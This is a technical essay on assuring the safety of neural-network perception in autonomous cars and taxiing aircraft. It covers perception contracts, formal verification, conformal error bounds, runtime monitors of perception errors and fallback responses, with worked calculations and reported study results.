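The stopped-car example in the ISCaP safety case can be reworked with a contract. A car travelling at 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) that brakes at 2.86 m/s² needs 11.11²/(2 × 2.86), or about 21.6 metres, to stop. If half a second passes between the sensor reading and the start of braking, the car travels another 5.6 metres, for a total of about 27 metres.

Suppose the car starts to brake when the reported gap falls to a threshold D, and keeps braking until it stops. If perception can overestimate the gap by up to ε, the true gap may already be as small as D − ε at that moment. With v for the speed, b for the braking rate and ρ for the reaction time, the car is certain to stop in time if

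$$D \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} + v\rho + \varepsilon$$

An error of up to 2 metres therefore raises the threshold from about 27 to 29 metres. When perception is exact, the car brakes about 0.2 seconds earlier than it needs to. If the engineers leave out the 2-metre margin and perception overestimates the distance by that much, it hits the stopped car at about 3.4 m/s, or 12 km/h.

The contract can limit some errors more strictly than others. When the stopped car is 80 metres away, overestimating the distance by 10 metres is harmless because the autonomous car does not need to brake yet. Underestimates only make it brake early, so a contract against hitting the car in front does not have to limit them, although early braking could endanger a car following closely.

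When perception misses a car, its overestimate of the gap exceeds every bound ε, because it does not report a gap and the controller treats the gap as infinite. If the contract permits the output "no car" when a stopped car is 27 metres ahead, correctness fails because the autonomous car drives on. If the contract forbids that output, conformance fails every time the network misses a car. Miao and colleagues show an example from their simulations, in which the detector misses the vehicle ahead in bad weather.

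Engineers can add a time limit to the contract, such as a rule that no car within 60 metres goes undetected for more than five images in a row. At ten images a second, this raises the threshold by another 5.6 metres, and the proof holds again. But a detector that never recognises mirror-finished tankers would break the rule every time the car came up behind one.

### Putting the camera into the proof

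A contract describes the network's outputs but not its input images. Other researchers include the network itself in the proof, so they need a mathematical description of the images it will receive. Much of this work concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway or runway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, a neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. These two numbers are enough to describe the aircraft's position for this task, which makes the problem far smaller than driving on a city street.

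*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates a runway image for any position and heading. Verification software can then analyse the image generator, the perception network and the steering as one system. The aim was to prove that a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s stays on the runway and moves towards the centre. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the analysis became manageable only after drastic simplification. The researchers reduced the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour (216,000 numbers) to 8 × 16 in grey (128 numbers), and replaced the image generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

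*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the geometry of the camera to calculate how the image depends on the aircraft's position during landing. This suits a runway, whose shape is known in advance, but nobody has a comparable formula for pedestrians.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, extend the method to a car braking for a stationary obstacle. Their "world model" is a learned simulator that generates camera images. Its inputs include physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof over a range of inputs covers a known range of conditions. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, their software tried to find a run that ends in a collision or prove that no run does.

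| | Grey images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells with a collision | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| Computing time (GPU-hours) | 1,043 | 550 |

An earlier method had left 3,868 of the grey cells undecided, so this is progress. However, the images are only 32 × 32 pixels, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They also had to use a less accurate perception network for the colour images. Its average distance error is 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for the original network, but in about ten GPU-hours the software proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and only 10 with the original.

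The guarantee applies to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues state that nothing formally connects their generator to a real camera, and they trained and tested it on images from a driving simulator. The complete result is for grey images and uses an older, less faithful generator. Its images score 0.45 for structural similarity to the simulator's, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.82 for the new colour generator.

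### Taxiing with measured error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replace the camera and network with a table of error rates, so they don't have to model the images. They ran the network, TaxiNet, on 11,108 images and counted how often it gave each answer for each true position. To keep the table small, they grouped positions into five bands across the taxiway and headings into three. TaxiNet correctly identified 96 per cent of leftward headings but only 52 per cent of rightward ones, perhaps because of where the camera is mounted.

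Software called a probabilistic model checker then calculated how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway, or turn more than 35 degrees, within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second, but the calculation treated the measured rates as exact. When Păsăreanu and colleagues used confidence intervals to allow for sampling error, they could not complete the calculation for more than four steps within two hours.

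The confidence analysis also left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never placed an aircraft to the right of the centreline when it was actually on the far left, but the data included only 398 images from that position. By the rule of three, the true rate of that error could be about 0.75 per cent.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples and that conditions stay the same. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, shows that the second assumption can fail badly. They tested a similar system for NASA in a flight simulator. The network had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., and its success rate fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. A shadow also persists from one image to the next, which undermines the independence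 assumption. The paper's remedy is to let the system operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., which in effect adds a condition to the contract.

They also simulated dirt on the lens. A patch of dirt had little effect in most positions but prevented successful taxiing in a few. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so their design switches to it when a patch appears in one of the critical positions. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so testing every combination of conditions was impractical. They therefore used a statistical model to choose each run, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe starting positions. The resulting boundary is an estimate, useful for setting limits but not a proof.

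The studies also define safety differently. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was for the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Păsăreanu and colleagues allow 8 metres, and the NASA study allows about 12 metres (40 feet).

### Correcting perception without ground truth

A contract gives the possible outputs for a known true state, whereas a car on the road knows the output and needs the possible true states. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract. For an output y, the possible states are

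$$M^{-1}(y)=\{x : y\in M(x)\}$$

The car then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were true. If perception reports a gap of 30 metres and may overestimate by up to 2 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 28 metres. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes a similar method, which works back from each perceived value to its possible error and gives that error to the controller.

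Miao and colleagues tested their method in a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. One neural network detected the vehicle and another the lane markings. A third network learned the reversed contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering methods gave 54 scenarios.

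With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely. With the neural networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather and either left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the time to finish by an average of 2.8 per cent. The researchers chose five kinds of severe weather, so these figures do not measure how often the method would help in ordinary driving.

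In all 12 remaining scenarios, the true state at some point lay outside the set of possible states given by the reversed contract, so the proof of safety did not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state for 91.2 per cent of readings. Although the perception networks were the same, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one steering method, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. Some controllers evidently stay safe more often than others when the contract does not hold.

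### Guarding actions when the error rates are uncertain

The method of Miao and colleagues guards equally against every state in the set, however improbable. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use probabilities instead. Like Păsăreanu and colleagues, they count how often perception gives each output in each true state, but they keep an exact confidence interval for each rate. A guard, called a shield, uses these intervals and the history of outputs to bound the probability of each possible state. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least β for every combination of rates within the intervals.

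In their worked example, the system is in one of two states, and an action is safe only in state 1. The guard starts with a probability of between 0.4 and 0.6 for state 1. Perception then gives an output that occurs 70 to 90 per cent of the time in state 1 and 20 to 40 per cent of the time in state 2. The lowest probability of state 1 consistent with these figures is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\approx0.54$$

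The highest is 0.87. The guard uses the lower figure, so it blocks the action if β is 0.6.

Scarbro and Mangal simulated TaxiNet for 20 steps and a robot avoiding obstacles on a grid for 25 steps, with 200 runs for each setting. They compared the interval guard with one that treats the measured rates as exact. The table gives each guard's results at the value of β that produced the fewest failures. A run is "stuck" if the guard blocks every action.

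| System and guard | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, exact rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet, intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles, exact rates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles, intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The intervals reduce failures in both systems, but on the obstacle grid they do so mostly by stopping the robot. Choosing the best of nine values of β also makes the results look somewhat better than they are. On TaxiNet, the interval guard failed in 25.5 per cent of runs with β at 0.90 and in 34 per cent with the stricter value of 0.95, though the difference may be partly due to chance.

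The formal guarantee is much weaker than the observed performance. In these simulations, the guard keeps the system safe for H steps with a probability of at least β^H, provided the true rates lie within the intervals. With β at 0.95 and 20 steps, that is 36 per cent, whereas 66 per cent of the runs avoided failure. A guarantee of 99 per cent over 20 steps would require β to be about 0.9995. The method was also too slow for the two larger test systems, which had 82 and 344 states, compared with 16 for the simplified TaxiNet.

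### Getting the bound from data

Every one of these methods needs error bounds from somewhere. Conformal prediction is a way to calculate a bound from past errors without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Suppose engineers record n approaches to stopped cars and note the largest overestimate of the gap in each. They choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the overestimates from smallest to largest, and take as their bound q the one in position

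$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The overestimate in the next approach then stays within q with a probability of at least 1 − α. The reason is simple: if the new approach is like the recorded ones, its overestimate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 approaches and α at 1 per cent, q is the tenth largest overestimate. If that is 2 metres, the engineers can use 2 metres as ε in the braking calculation.

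The car would then stop in time in at least 99 per cent of approaches. At 80 approaches an hour, the rate assumed for the small city in the ISCaP example, this still allows almost one approach an hour to exceed the bound. If perception never reports the car during an approach, the overestimate is infinite, and ten such approaches among the 999 make q infinite.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Successive images of the same car violate this condition because errors persist from one image to the next. Taking one figure per approach, as above, avoids this, though approaches on the same foggy morning may still be related.

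Exchangeability also fails when conditions change, and Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways they can. A new planner may bring the car into different situations, for example by following other vehicles more closely, even if perception performs as before in each situation. Or perception may perform differently in the same situation, for example because of fog. They note that researchers have extended conformal prediction to handle some kinds of change.

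Their own method handles a new planner well because it measures error rates separately for each state. They also argue that the intervals give some protection when the rates themselves change, but this protection is limited. The intervals allow for sampling error, so they narrow as engineers collect more data, but more data from clear weather does not reduce the effect of fog on the error rates.

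Scarbro and Mangal also compared their interval guard with an earlier conformal guard, using a different set of simulated TaxiNet data. At its safest setting, the conformal guard failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent. The interval guard failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent. The test involved no change of conditions, so it shows only that the conformal guard was more cautious.

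### How much testing the proof replaces

A contract divides the safety argument between mathematics and statistics. If the proof is correct and the car brakes as assumed, the car can hit the stopped vehicle only when perception breaks the contract, so

$$P(\text{collision})\le P(\text{perception breaks the contract})$$

The right-hand side remains a matter for testing. The assumption about braking also needs evidence, because a slippery road lengthens the stopping distance.

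Supporters value the division because it lets different teams work separately. Miao and colleagues point out that conventional software engineering relies on specifications to test components one at a time, and that learned components have lacked them. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise present their method as a way to develop the network separately from the conventional system. After retraining the network, engineers have to repeat the conformance test but not the proof.

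Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) argue in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that showing a network to be robust on individual images does not settle how the aircraft behaves over many steps, and that formal verification with natural images is intractable. They instead search for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that makes a taxiing aircraft fail. The 2026 braking proofs, which Kochenderfer also worked on, do cover many steps, but they use generated images and so do not answer the objection about natural images.

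The contract makes the test more precise, because a tester has to count only the errors that exceed the bound and does not have to estimate how many of them would cause a crash. But it does not shorten the test for a given failure rate. For a conformal failure rate of 1 in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 recorded approaches, or about 12,500 hours of driving at 80 approaches an hour. With that minimum sample, the bound is the largest overestimate recorded, so a single missed car makes it infinite. The conformal guarantee is also an average over all the samples the engineers might have collected. For 95 per cent confidence in the bound they actually obtained, they need about three million approaches, the same number as under the rule of three.

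## Detecting during operation that the world model is wrong

A proof based on a perception contract stops applying as soon as perception breaks the contract. To detect this, the car needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the car can rely on perception's inputs and outputs.

A car has no access to ground truth while driving, such as the true positions of pedestrians, so a monitor can only compare imperfect sources of information with each other. It can compare the sensor data with the detector's training data, several outputs of the same network with one another, one sensor's detections with another's, or the current scene with what the world model predicted a moment earlier. All these comparisons miss errors that both sides share.

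*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the available methods and finds that research does not yet show which work best, because studies use different tests and reach conflicting results. Several methods performed poorly in an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

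### Unfamiliar inputs

A network is more likely to make mistakes on images unlike those it learned from. A monitor can recognise such images using an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Developers train the autoencoder on the first network's training images, so it usually reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. During operation, the monitor compares each camera image with its reconstruction and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

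*Connected Dependability Cage* reports a test of an unfamiliar-input monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. A person lay on the ground in the car's path, a posture missing from the training data. The monitor flagged the scene and the car made an emergency stop. When the test was repeated after the perception model was retrained on the recorded scene, the model recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm. The test was qualitative and gives no rates for missed errors or false alarms. The second result is weak evidence of how the model would handle people lying on other roads, because it had learned from this scene.

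The method's main weakness is that an unfamiliar image is not necessarily one that the detector gets wrong. The detector may correctly identify a pedestrian in an unusual coat and miss one in an ordinary scene. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want designers to judge monitors by how well they detect the network's actual errors. By that standard, most unfamiliar-input monitors in the earlier benchmark had high rates of both false alarms and misses. This may be because two networks trained on the same images can learn different features, so the detector can still get an image wrong when the autoencoder reconstructs it well.

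Rabiee and Biswas (2023) point out in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* that checks for unfamiliar inputs can also miss errors caused by too little information in the sensor data. If the training data include many dark street scenes, an image of a pedestrian in deep shadow can look familiar even though nobody could reliably find the pedestrian in it. Jha and colleagues consider these checks prudent but think they add little to assurance, and note that changing a few pixels can often defeat them.

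### A monitor that learns when the detector performs badly

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, train a monitor for one particular network. Theirs accompanies a classifier that reads speed-limit signs and is 98 per cent accurate on clear images. They took 4,110 test images and added haze and blur at five levels each, including none, which gave 25 combinations. To add haze, they mixed each pixel x with a fixed haze colour C:

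$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C$$

ε sets the thickness of the haze. The classifier's accuracy was measured under each combination, and the combinations were sorted into three groups, each with its own response.

| Classifier's accuracy | Combinations of haze and blur | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent or more | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40 to 70 per cent | 7 | Limit the top speed |
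| Below 40 per cent | 3 | Hand over to a person or stop |

They then trained a network to identify the group from a single image, and it was right 92 per cent of the time. Always answering "drive normally" would have scored 60 per cent. The 92 per cent figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers mixed the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both.

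The monitor estimates how difficult the conditions are, not whether the classifier has misread a particular sign. Even if it always identified the right group, it would raise no alarm for the 2 per cent of clear images that the classifier gets wrong. In the worst conditions that still count as normal, the classifier may misread almost three signs in ten. The developers also left some disturbances out of the monitor's training data, such as a sticker on a sign. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that real conditions involve more factors and that real haze is not uniform.

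### The network's own uncertainty

Classifiers give each possible class a score, such as 0.98 for "vehicle", and it is tempting to read this as the probability that the answer is right. The scores usually come from a formula called softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a network's raw outputs for vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle are 6, 2 and 1, softmax gives "vehicle" a score of about 0.98. This shows only that one raw output was well above the others. If the object is a dog, the scores for the three classes still add up to 1, and one of them may be close to 1.

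Other methods obtain several answers and measure how much they vary. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network repeatedly, switching off a different random selection of its units each time. An ensemble uses several networks trained from different random starting points. Rabiee and Biswas note that computing time grows in proportion to the number of runs or networks. For example, if ten images arrive each second, a network that takes 20 milliseconds per image can run at most five times before the next image arrives.

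Ferreira and colleagues report that methods based on adjusted softmax scores show promise for detecting new kinds of object and degraded images, but seem to do worse at detecting the network's errors. Methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow to use in a moving vehicle.

All these methods miss confident mistakes. If the training data contained no overturned lorries, the networks in an ensemble may all classify a road as empty when an overturned lorry is blocking it, even if they were trained from different starting points.

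### Comparing one sensor with another

A second kind of sensor can reveal an error that a network makes with confidence. *Connected Dependability Cage* reports a test in which a box bearing a poster of a car stood in front of the test vehicle. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network did not identify a vehicle. When the box entered the area the test vehicle needed for braking and steering, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. The test vehicle had only two perception models, too few for the majority vote in the full design, so the monitor could not identify which was wrong.

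Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, combine many comparisons to identify the faulty component. They tested their method in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo produces separate lists of obstacles from camera, lidar and radar, then fuses them into a fourth list. The monitor runs three tests on each of the six pairs of lists: whether both contain the same number of obstacles in the area they share, whether matching obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether they have the same class. If the camera list disagrees with the other three, which agree with one another, the camera is probably at fault. The monitor uses a graph that links each of the 18 tests to the faults that could make it fail, and searches for the most probable set of faults.

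With tests at a single moment, the best method correctly judged whether a fault was present for about 93.3 per cent of all possible faults, and about 96.7 per cent of those in the obstacle lists. These figures make the method look better than it is, because most possible faults are absent most of the time. For the lists, the published percentages correspond to 1,980 judgements, of which 146 involved a real fault, so always answering "no fault" would have been right 92.6 per cent of the time. The method identified 98 of the real faults, missed 48 and reported 17 that did not exist.

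Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous faults their tests are guaranteed to identify. If a test always fails when either list contains a fault, the monitor can identify any combination of up to five faults. If a test may pass when both lists are wrong in the same way, the number falls to three. If a test may pass whenever there is any fault, there is no guarantee.

The probabilistic version of the method handles shared errors badly because it multiplies the chances that the test misses each fault. Suppose a test misses a fault in either list 10 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If both detectors are at fault, the formula gives the test a 1 per cent chance of passing (0.1 × 0.1). But if both have missed the same pedestrian, their lists agree and the test will almost certainly pass.

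In a separate simulation, a deer crosses the road in front of the car. Radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed only 1.4 seconds to brake to a stop. For a few metres of the approach, the deer was outside the radar's field of view and both camera and lidar missed it, so the tests passed and the alarm stopped even though the car was closer to the deer. In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

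Rabiee and Biswas use the same kind of comparison to train a monitor that predicts perception errors from new sensor data. The robot finds inconsistencies between sensors, and between successive moments, in its recorded data and trains the monitor on them. It needs no human labels and can keep learning in the place where it works. But if its sensors share an error, the comparison doesn't reveal it, and the monitor learns to treat that situation as reliable.

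### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose perception makes a dangerous error in 1 frame in 10,000. A monitor flags 95 per cent of the frames with an error and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The probability that a flagged frame really contains an error is

$$\frac{0.0001\times0.95}{0.0001\times0.95+0.9999\times0.01}\approx 0.0094$$

At 10 frames a second, the monitor raises about 3.4 correct alarms and 360 false ones an hour, so under 1 per cent of its alarms are correct. Even if it caught every error, only about 1 per cent would be correct, because nearly all the alarms come from the far more numerous frames without an error.

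The monitor tested on Apollo had a similar false-alarm rate. It reported a fault in 17 of the 1,834 judgements in which the list had none, or 0.93 per cent. The researchers designed the scenarios to cause trouble, and about 1 judgement in 14 involved a real fault, so 85 per cent of the reported faults were real. If the error rates were the same but only 1 judgement in 10,000 involved a real fault, about 0.7 per cent of the reported faults would be real. The monitor might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary roads, but the test does not show this.

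A persistence rule, which requires several high-risk inputs before a warning, can remove many false alarms. Vardal and colleagues suggest such a rule because one wrong output may not affect the vehicle. In the example above, suppose the car responds only after three flagged frames in a row, and each real error lasts ten frames. There would then be 0.36 errors an hour, and the monitor would catch nearly all of them. The number of false alarms would depend on whether false flags also persist across frames.

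| Rule and pattern of false flags | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at every flagged frame | 3.4 | 360 | 0.9% |
| Three in a row; false flags independent | 0.36 | 0.036 | 91% |
| Three in a row; 1 in 100 false flags belongs to a ten-frame run | 0.36 | 0.40 | 48% |
| Three in a row; all false flags come in ten-frame runs | 0.36 | 36 | 1% |

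False flags often persist, because a mural or a wet road that looks unfamiliar in one frame will probably look unfamiliar in the next. The rule then merges many false flags into one alarm, but that alarm is no more likely to be correct. Waiting for two more frames also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres.

Designers can also make the monitor ignore differences that do not affect safety. The cross-sensor monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* compares only objects inside a zone that depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. This prevents alarms about a parked car two streets away, but a smaller zone leaves less time to respond.

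Detection rates alone are not enough to judge whether a monitor is worthwhile, because false alarms have drawbacks. Ferreira and colleagues describe an evaluation that measures the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability, which includes unnecessary stops. Researchers can estimate all three by running the same simulated journeys with and without the monitor. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that raises too many false warnings.

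### Predicting what the sensors should report

Jha and colleagues base perception on comparing sensor readings with a prediction. They call this model-centred assurance because it aims to keep the world model a safe approximation of reality. They argue that a model built up over many frames contains far more information than any single sensor reading, so one reading should rarely change it much. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, let each new classification overwrite the information it had gathered about the pedestrian.

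Perception usually works from effect to cause, as when a detector infers objects from an image. A system that already has a world model can also work in the other direction, by predicting each sensor's next reading and comparing it with the actual one. This method is called predictive processing, and the difference between the predicted and actual readings is the prediction error.

The detector can also use the prediction to narrow its search. Lane markings, for example, move little from one camera image to the next, so a system that projects the lanes forward can search near the predicted lines and continue them where the paint is worn. Jha and colleagues favour predicting a list of objects rather than individual pixels, because details such as a car's colour rarely matter.

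Small prediction errors adjust the model in much the same way as a Kalman filter, the method that many trackers use. In the simplest case, the model predicts a distance d with variance P, the sensor reports a distance z with variance R, and the new estimate is

$$d_{\text{new}} = d + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z-d)$$

Suppose the model predicts a van at 30 metres, and both the prediction and the sensor have a typical error of 0.5 metres. If the sensor reports 30.4 metres, the new estimate is the average, 30.2 metres. The prediction and the report typically differ by about 0.7 metres, so a report of 36 metres would differ by more than eight times the usual amount. Averaging would then make no sense, because something has gone wrong or the world has changed unexpectedly. Jha and colleagues call a large prediction error "surprise".

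When the system is unsure what an object is, it can keep several candidate models and favour the one that predicts the object's movement best. Bicycles usually travel with the traffic, while pedestrians often cross it. In Tempe, a model of someone walking across the road would have predicted steady sideways movement, and a model of a bicycle following the lane would have predicted almost none. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the two predictions differ by 1.4 metres after one second, a difference that lidar should easily detect.

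Surprise can also reveal an object that the detector does not recognise. Jha and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck, like the one a Tesla hit in Taiwan in June 2020. Even if the detector misses the truck, the truck hides cars that were visible a moment earlier. The model still predicts those cars, so their disappearance causes surprise.

### Responding to surprise

The system can respond to surprise by adjusting a sensor, the model or the car's situation. An upper level of software chooses among these responses using general knowledge and slower reasoning, while a lower level runs the continuous cycle of prediction and correction. Jha and colleagues compare the two levels to theories that divide human thinking into a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one. They recommend the design for engineering reasons, and its resemblance to human thought is not evidence that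 it is safe.

| Pattern of prediction errors | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, for a few frames | A temporary fault in sensing or interpretation | Ignore the sensor for a while and rely on extrapolation or other sensors |
| All cameras, persistently | Low sun or fog | Move into the shade of a truck, or infer the lanes from the movement of nearby cars |
| Many sensors at once | The world has changed in a way that the model did not predict | Revise the model or rebuild it from new sensor data |

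Treating a large prediction error in a single sensor as a temporary fault is risky. In the simulated deer crossing, radar was at first the only sensor that detected the animal, so this response would have made the system ignore the only correct report. A safer rule would distinguish between a sensor that detects an unexpected obstacle and one that stops detecting an obstacle already in the model. In both cases, the car would keep the obstacle in the model until it had stronger evidence that the road was clear.

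The upper level can also use knowledge of traffic rules. Suppose a car's camera identifies a van on a motorway, then reclassifies it as a bicycle as the car gets closer, because the van has a picture of a bicycle on its rear doors. Bicycles are not allowed on the motorway, so the system concludes that the object is still a van. But people sometimes break the rules, as the woman crossing the road in Tempe did, so the system should treat a cyclist on the motorway as less probable but not impossible.

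### Ghosts in hidden areas

The upper level also tries to prevent surprises. If a truck blocks the view, the system can infer that it couldn't detect a car behind the truck. It then adds a possible car to the world model, with a low probability. Jha and colleagues call such an object a ghost. The planner chooses an action that is safe whether or not the car exists, and the sensors determine whether it does once the truck is out of the way.

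A pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van shows what a ghost costs. Suppose she could appear 10 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s². The car can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2\times4} \le 10$$

The highest such speed is about 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). A car that guarded against every such ghost would have to stay near this speed on a street lined with parked vans, so designers must decide which ghosts are probable enough to affect its driving.

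The system can make similar inferences about other drivers. If a truck hides the autonomous car from another driver, the model should allow for that driver pulling out. Many brake lights ahead suggest a problem that is not yet visible, so the model's predictions about the traffic should become less certain.

Jha and colleagues argue that these changes can only make the model safer, because they reduce the number of actions that appear safe. This is true of ghosts, at least in the model, although unnecessary braking can still cause a rear-end collision. But some upper-level decisions can make an unsafe action appear safe. For example, reclassifying a bicycle as a van removes a possible cyclist from the model.

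### Errors that cause no surprise

A small prediction error shows that the model and the sensors agree, but both may be wrong. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that is blind to red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts none. Its sensors also report none, so the prediction error stays small until the vehicle hits one. Jha and colleagues rely on testing before release, mainly in simulation, to rule out such systemic perception faults.

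The same problem affects any object that perception has missed since it came into view. If the detector never finds a pedestrian standing by the road, the model does not predict her, so her absence from the detections does not contradict any prediction. Checking detections against predictions is much better at revealing that a known object has vanished, jumped or changed class than at revealing an object that was never in the model.

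Radar does not register colour, so it could detect a red car that the cameras miss, and its readings would then conflict with the model. The car might also reveal the error by blocking the view of something already in the model. But when Jha and colleagues rely on several sensors, they assume that the sensors' errors are independent, and two sensors that miss the same overturned truck will both indicate an empty road. The argument therefore still needs evidence about shared errors, the same requirement that makes redundant channels so hard to assure.

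### What has followed the 2020 proposal

The 2020 paper is purely conceptual, with no mathematics or case study. Jha and colleagues wrote that they were working on experiments, and that a critical next step was to assess whether surprises always occur when they should. They suggested testing this by introducing errors into a simulation. Slides by Jha and colleagues for a July 2022 workshop still list experimental validation as a need. The slides report that Jha and others had done some by then, but give no results.

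Ferreira and colleagues describe a later monitor, by Roy and others, that also draws on prediction and two-level reasoning. One layer learns which combinations of input, output and explanation normally occur together, and another uses the wider context. The survey classes the monitor among methods for checking a neural network's outputs and gives no performance figures for it. The monitor covers only part of the proposal, which also includes ghosts, traffic rules and choosing how to respond to surprise.

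One version of the Apollo experiments tested a simple form of prediction. The monitor also moved each obstacle forward according to its estimated speed and compared the result with the next obstacle list. The best method's overall accuracy rose only from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent. For faults in the lists, however, the highest precision of any method rose from about 90 to 97 per cent, so a smaller share of alarms were false. The small gain in accuracy is weak evidence against the full proposal, because the software compared only two successive moments and had no upper level of reasoning.

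### What the car can do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the car has a safe response. Some responses are meant to repair perception. If the monitor identifies fog, software can remove some of the haze from the image and run the detector again. If the system cannot tell whether an object is a car or a truck, it can record the object simply as a vehicle. It can switch to a backup sensor or use a higher-resolution one on the part of the scene it is unsure about. These responses depend on knowing what has gone wrong. Ferreira and colleagues note that for an object outside the network's known classes, the car cannot count on getting a better answer.

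Slowing down is useful even when the cause of an alarm is unknown. A car that needs about 36 metres to stop from 15 m/s needs only 17.5 metres from 10 m/s. Slowing between those speeds at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds. A false alarm does little harm if the car only slows gently, so an alarm too unreliable to justify an emergency stop can still justify slowing down if it is moderately reliable.

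Emergency stops require a much lower false-alarm rate. At the best rate in the table above, 0.036 false alarms an hour (one every 28 hours), a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 10 hours a day would make about 360 unnecessary emergency stops every day. Stopping is easier to justify for an aircraft taxiing slowly on a clear runway. Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated taxiing system in which four combined monitors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the neural network would have steered it off.

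The car can also hand control to a person, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that this is hazardous when the person must react quickly. The *Connected Dependability Cage* design includes a remote control centre, where an operator can view the car's sensor data, change its driving mode, order an emergency stop or drive it remotely. Remote operators may help when a stationary car cannot decide how to proceed, but are unlikely to help when the car is two seconds from a pedestrian.

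A more ambitious response is to keep driving with simpler software. Ferreira and colleagues describe switching to a simple controller as the most common approach, but note that it is hard to design one that does not need learned perception. In the *Connected Dependability Cage* design, the fallback groups lidar points into clusters and uses fixed rules about shape and size to identify vehicles and pedestrians. It represents a pedestrian as a cylinder, so it might not recognise the person lying in the car park. To be safe, it would have to treat the unclassified cluster as an obstacle and stop. The researchers have not yet tested the automatic switch to this fallback.

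## Watching perception errors after release

The tests behind a safety case apply to one version of the software, on the roads as they were at the time. Roads change after release, as new kinds of vehicle and new roadworks appear. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, questions the usual definition of a safety case because it refers to a given operating environment, whereas a driverless car's environment keeps changing and nobody has defined it completely. Developers also retrain the networks, and a new version can make errors that the old one did not.

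Some errors are also too rare to appear before release. A fault that occurs once every 5 million miles has about an 18 per cent chance of appearing in a million miles of testing. Over the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by June 2026, it would occur about 54 times.

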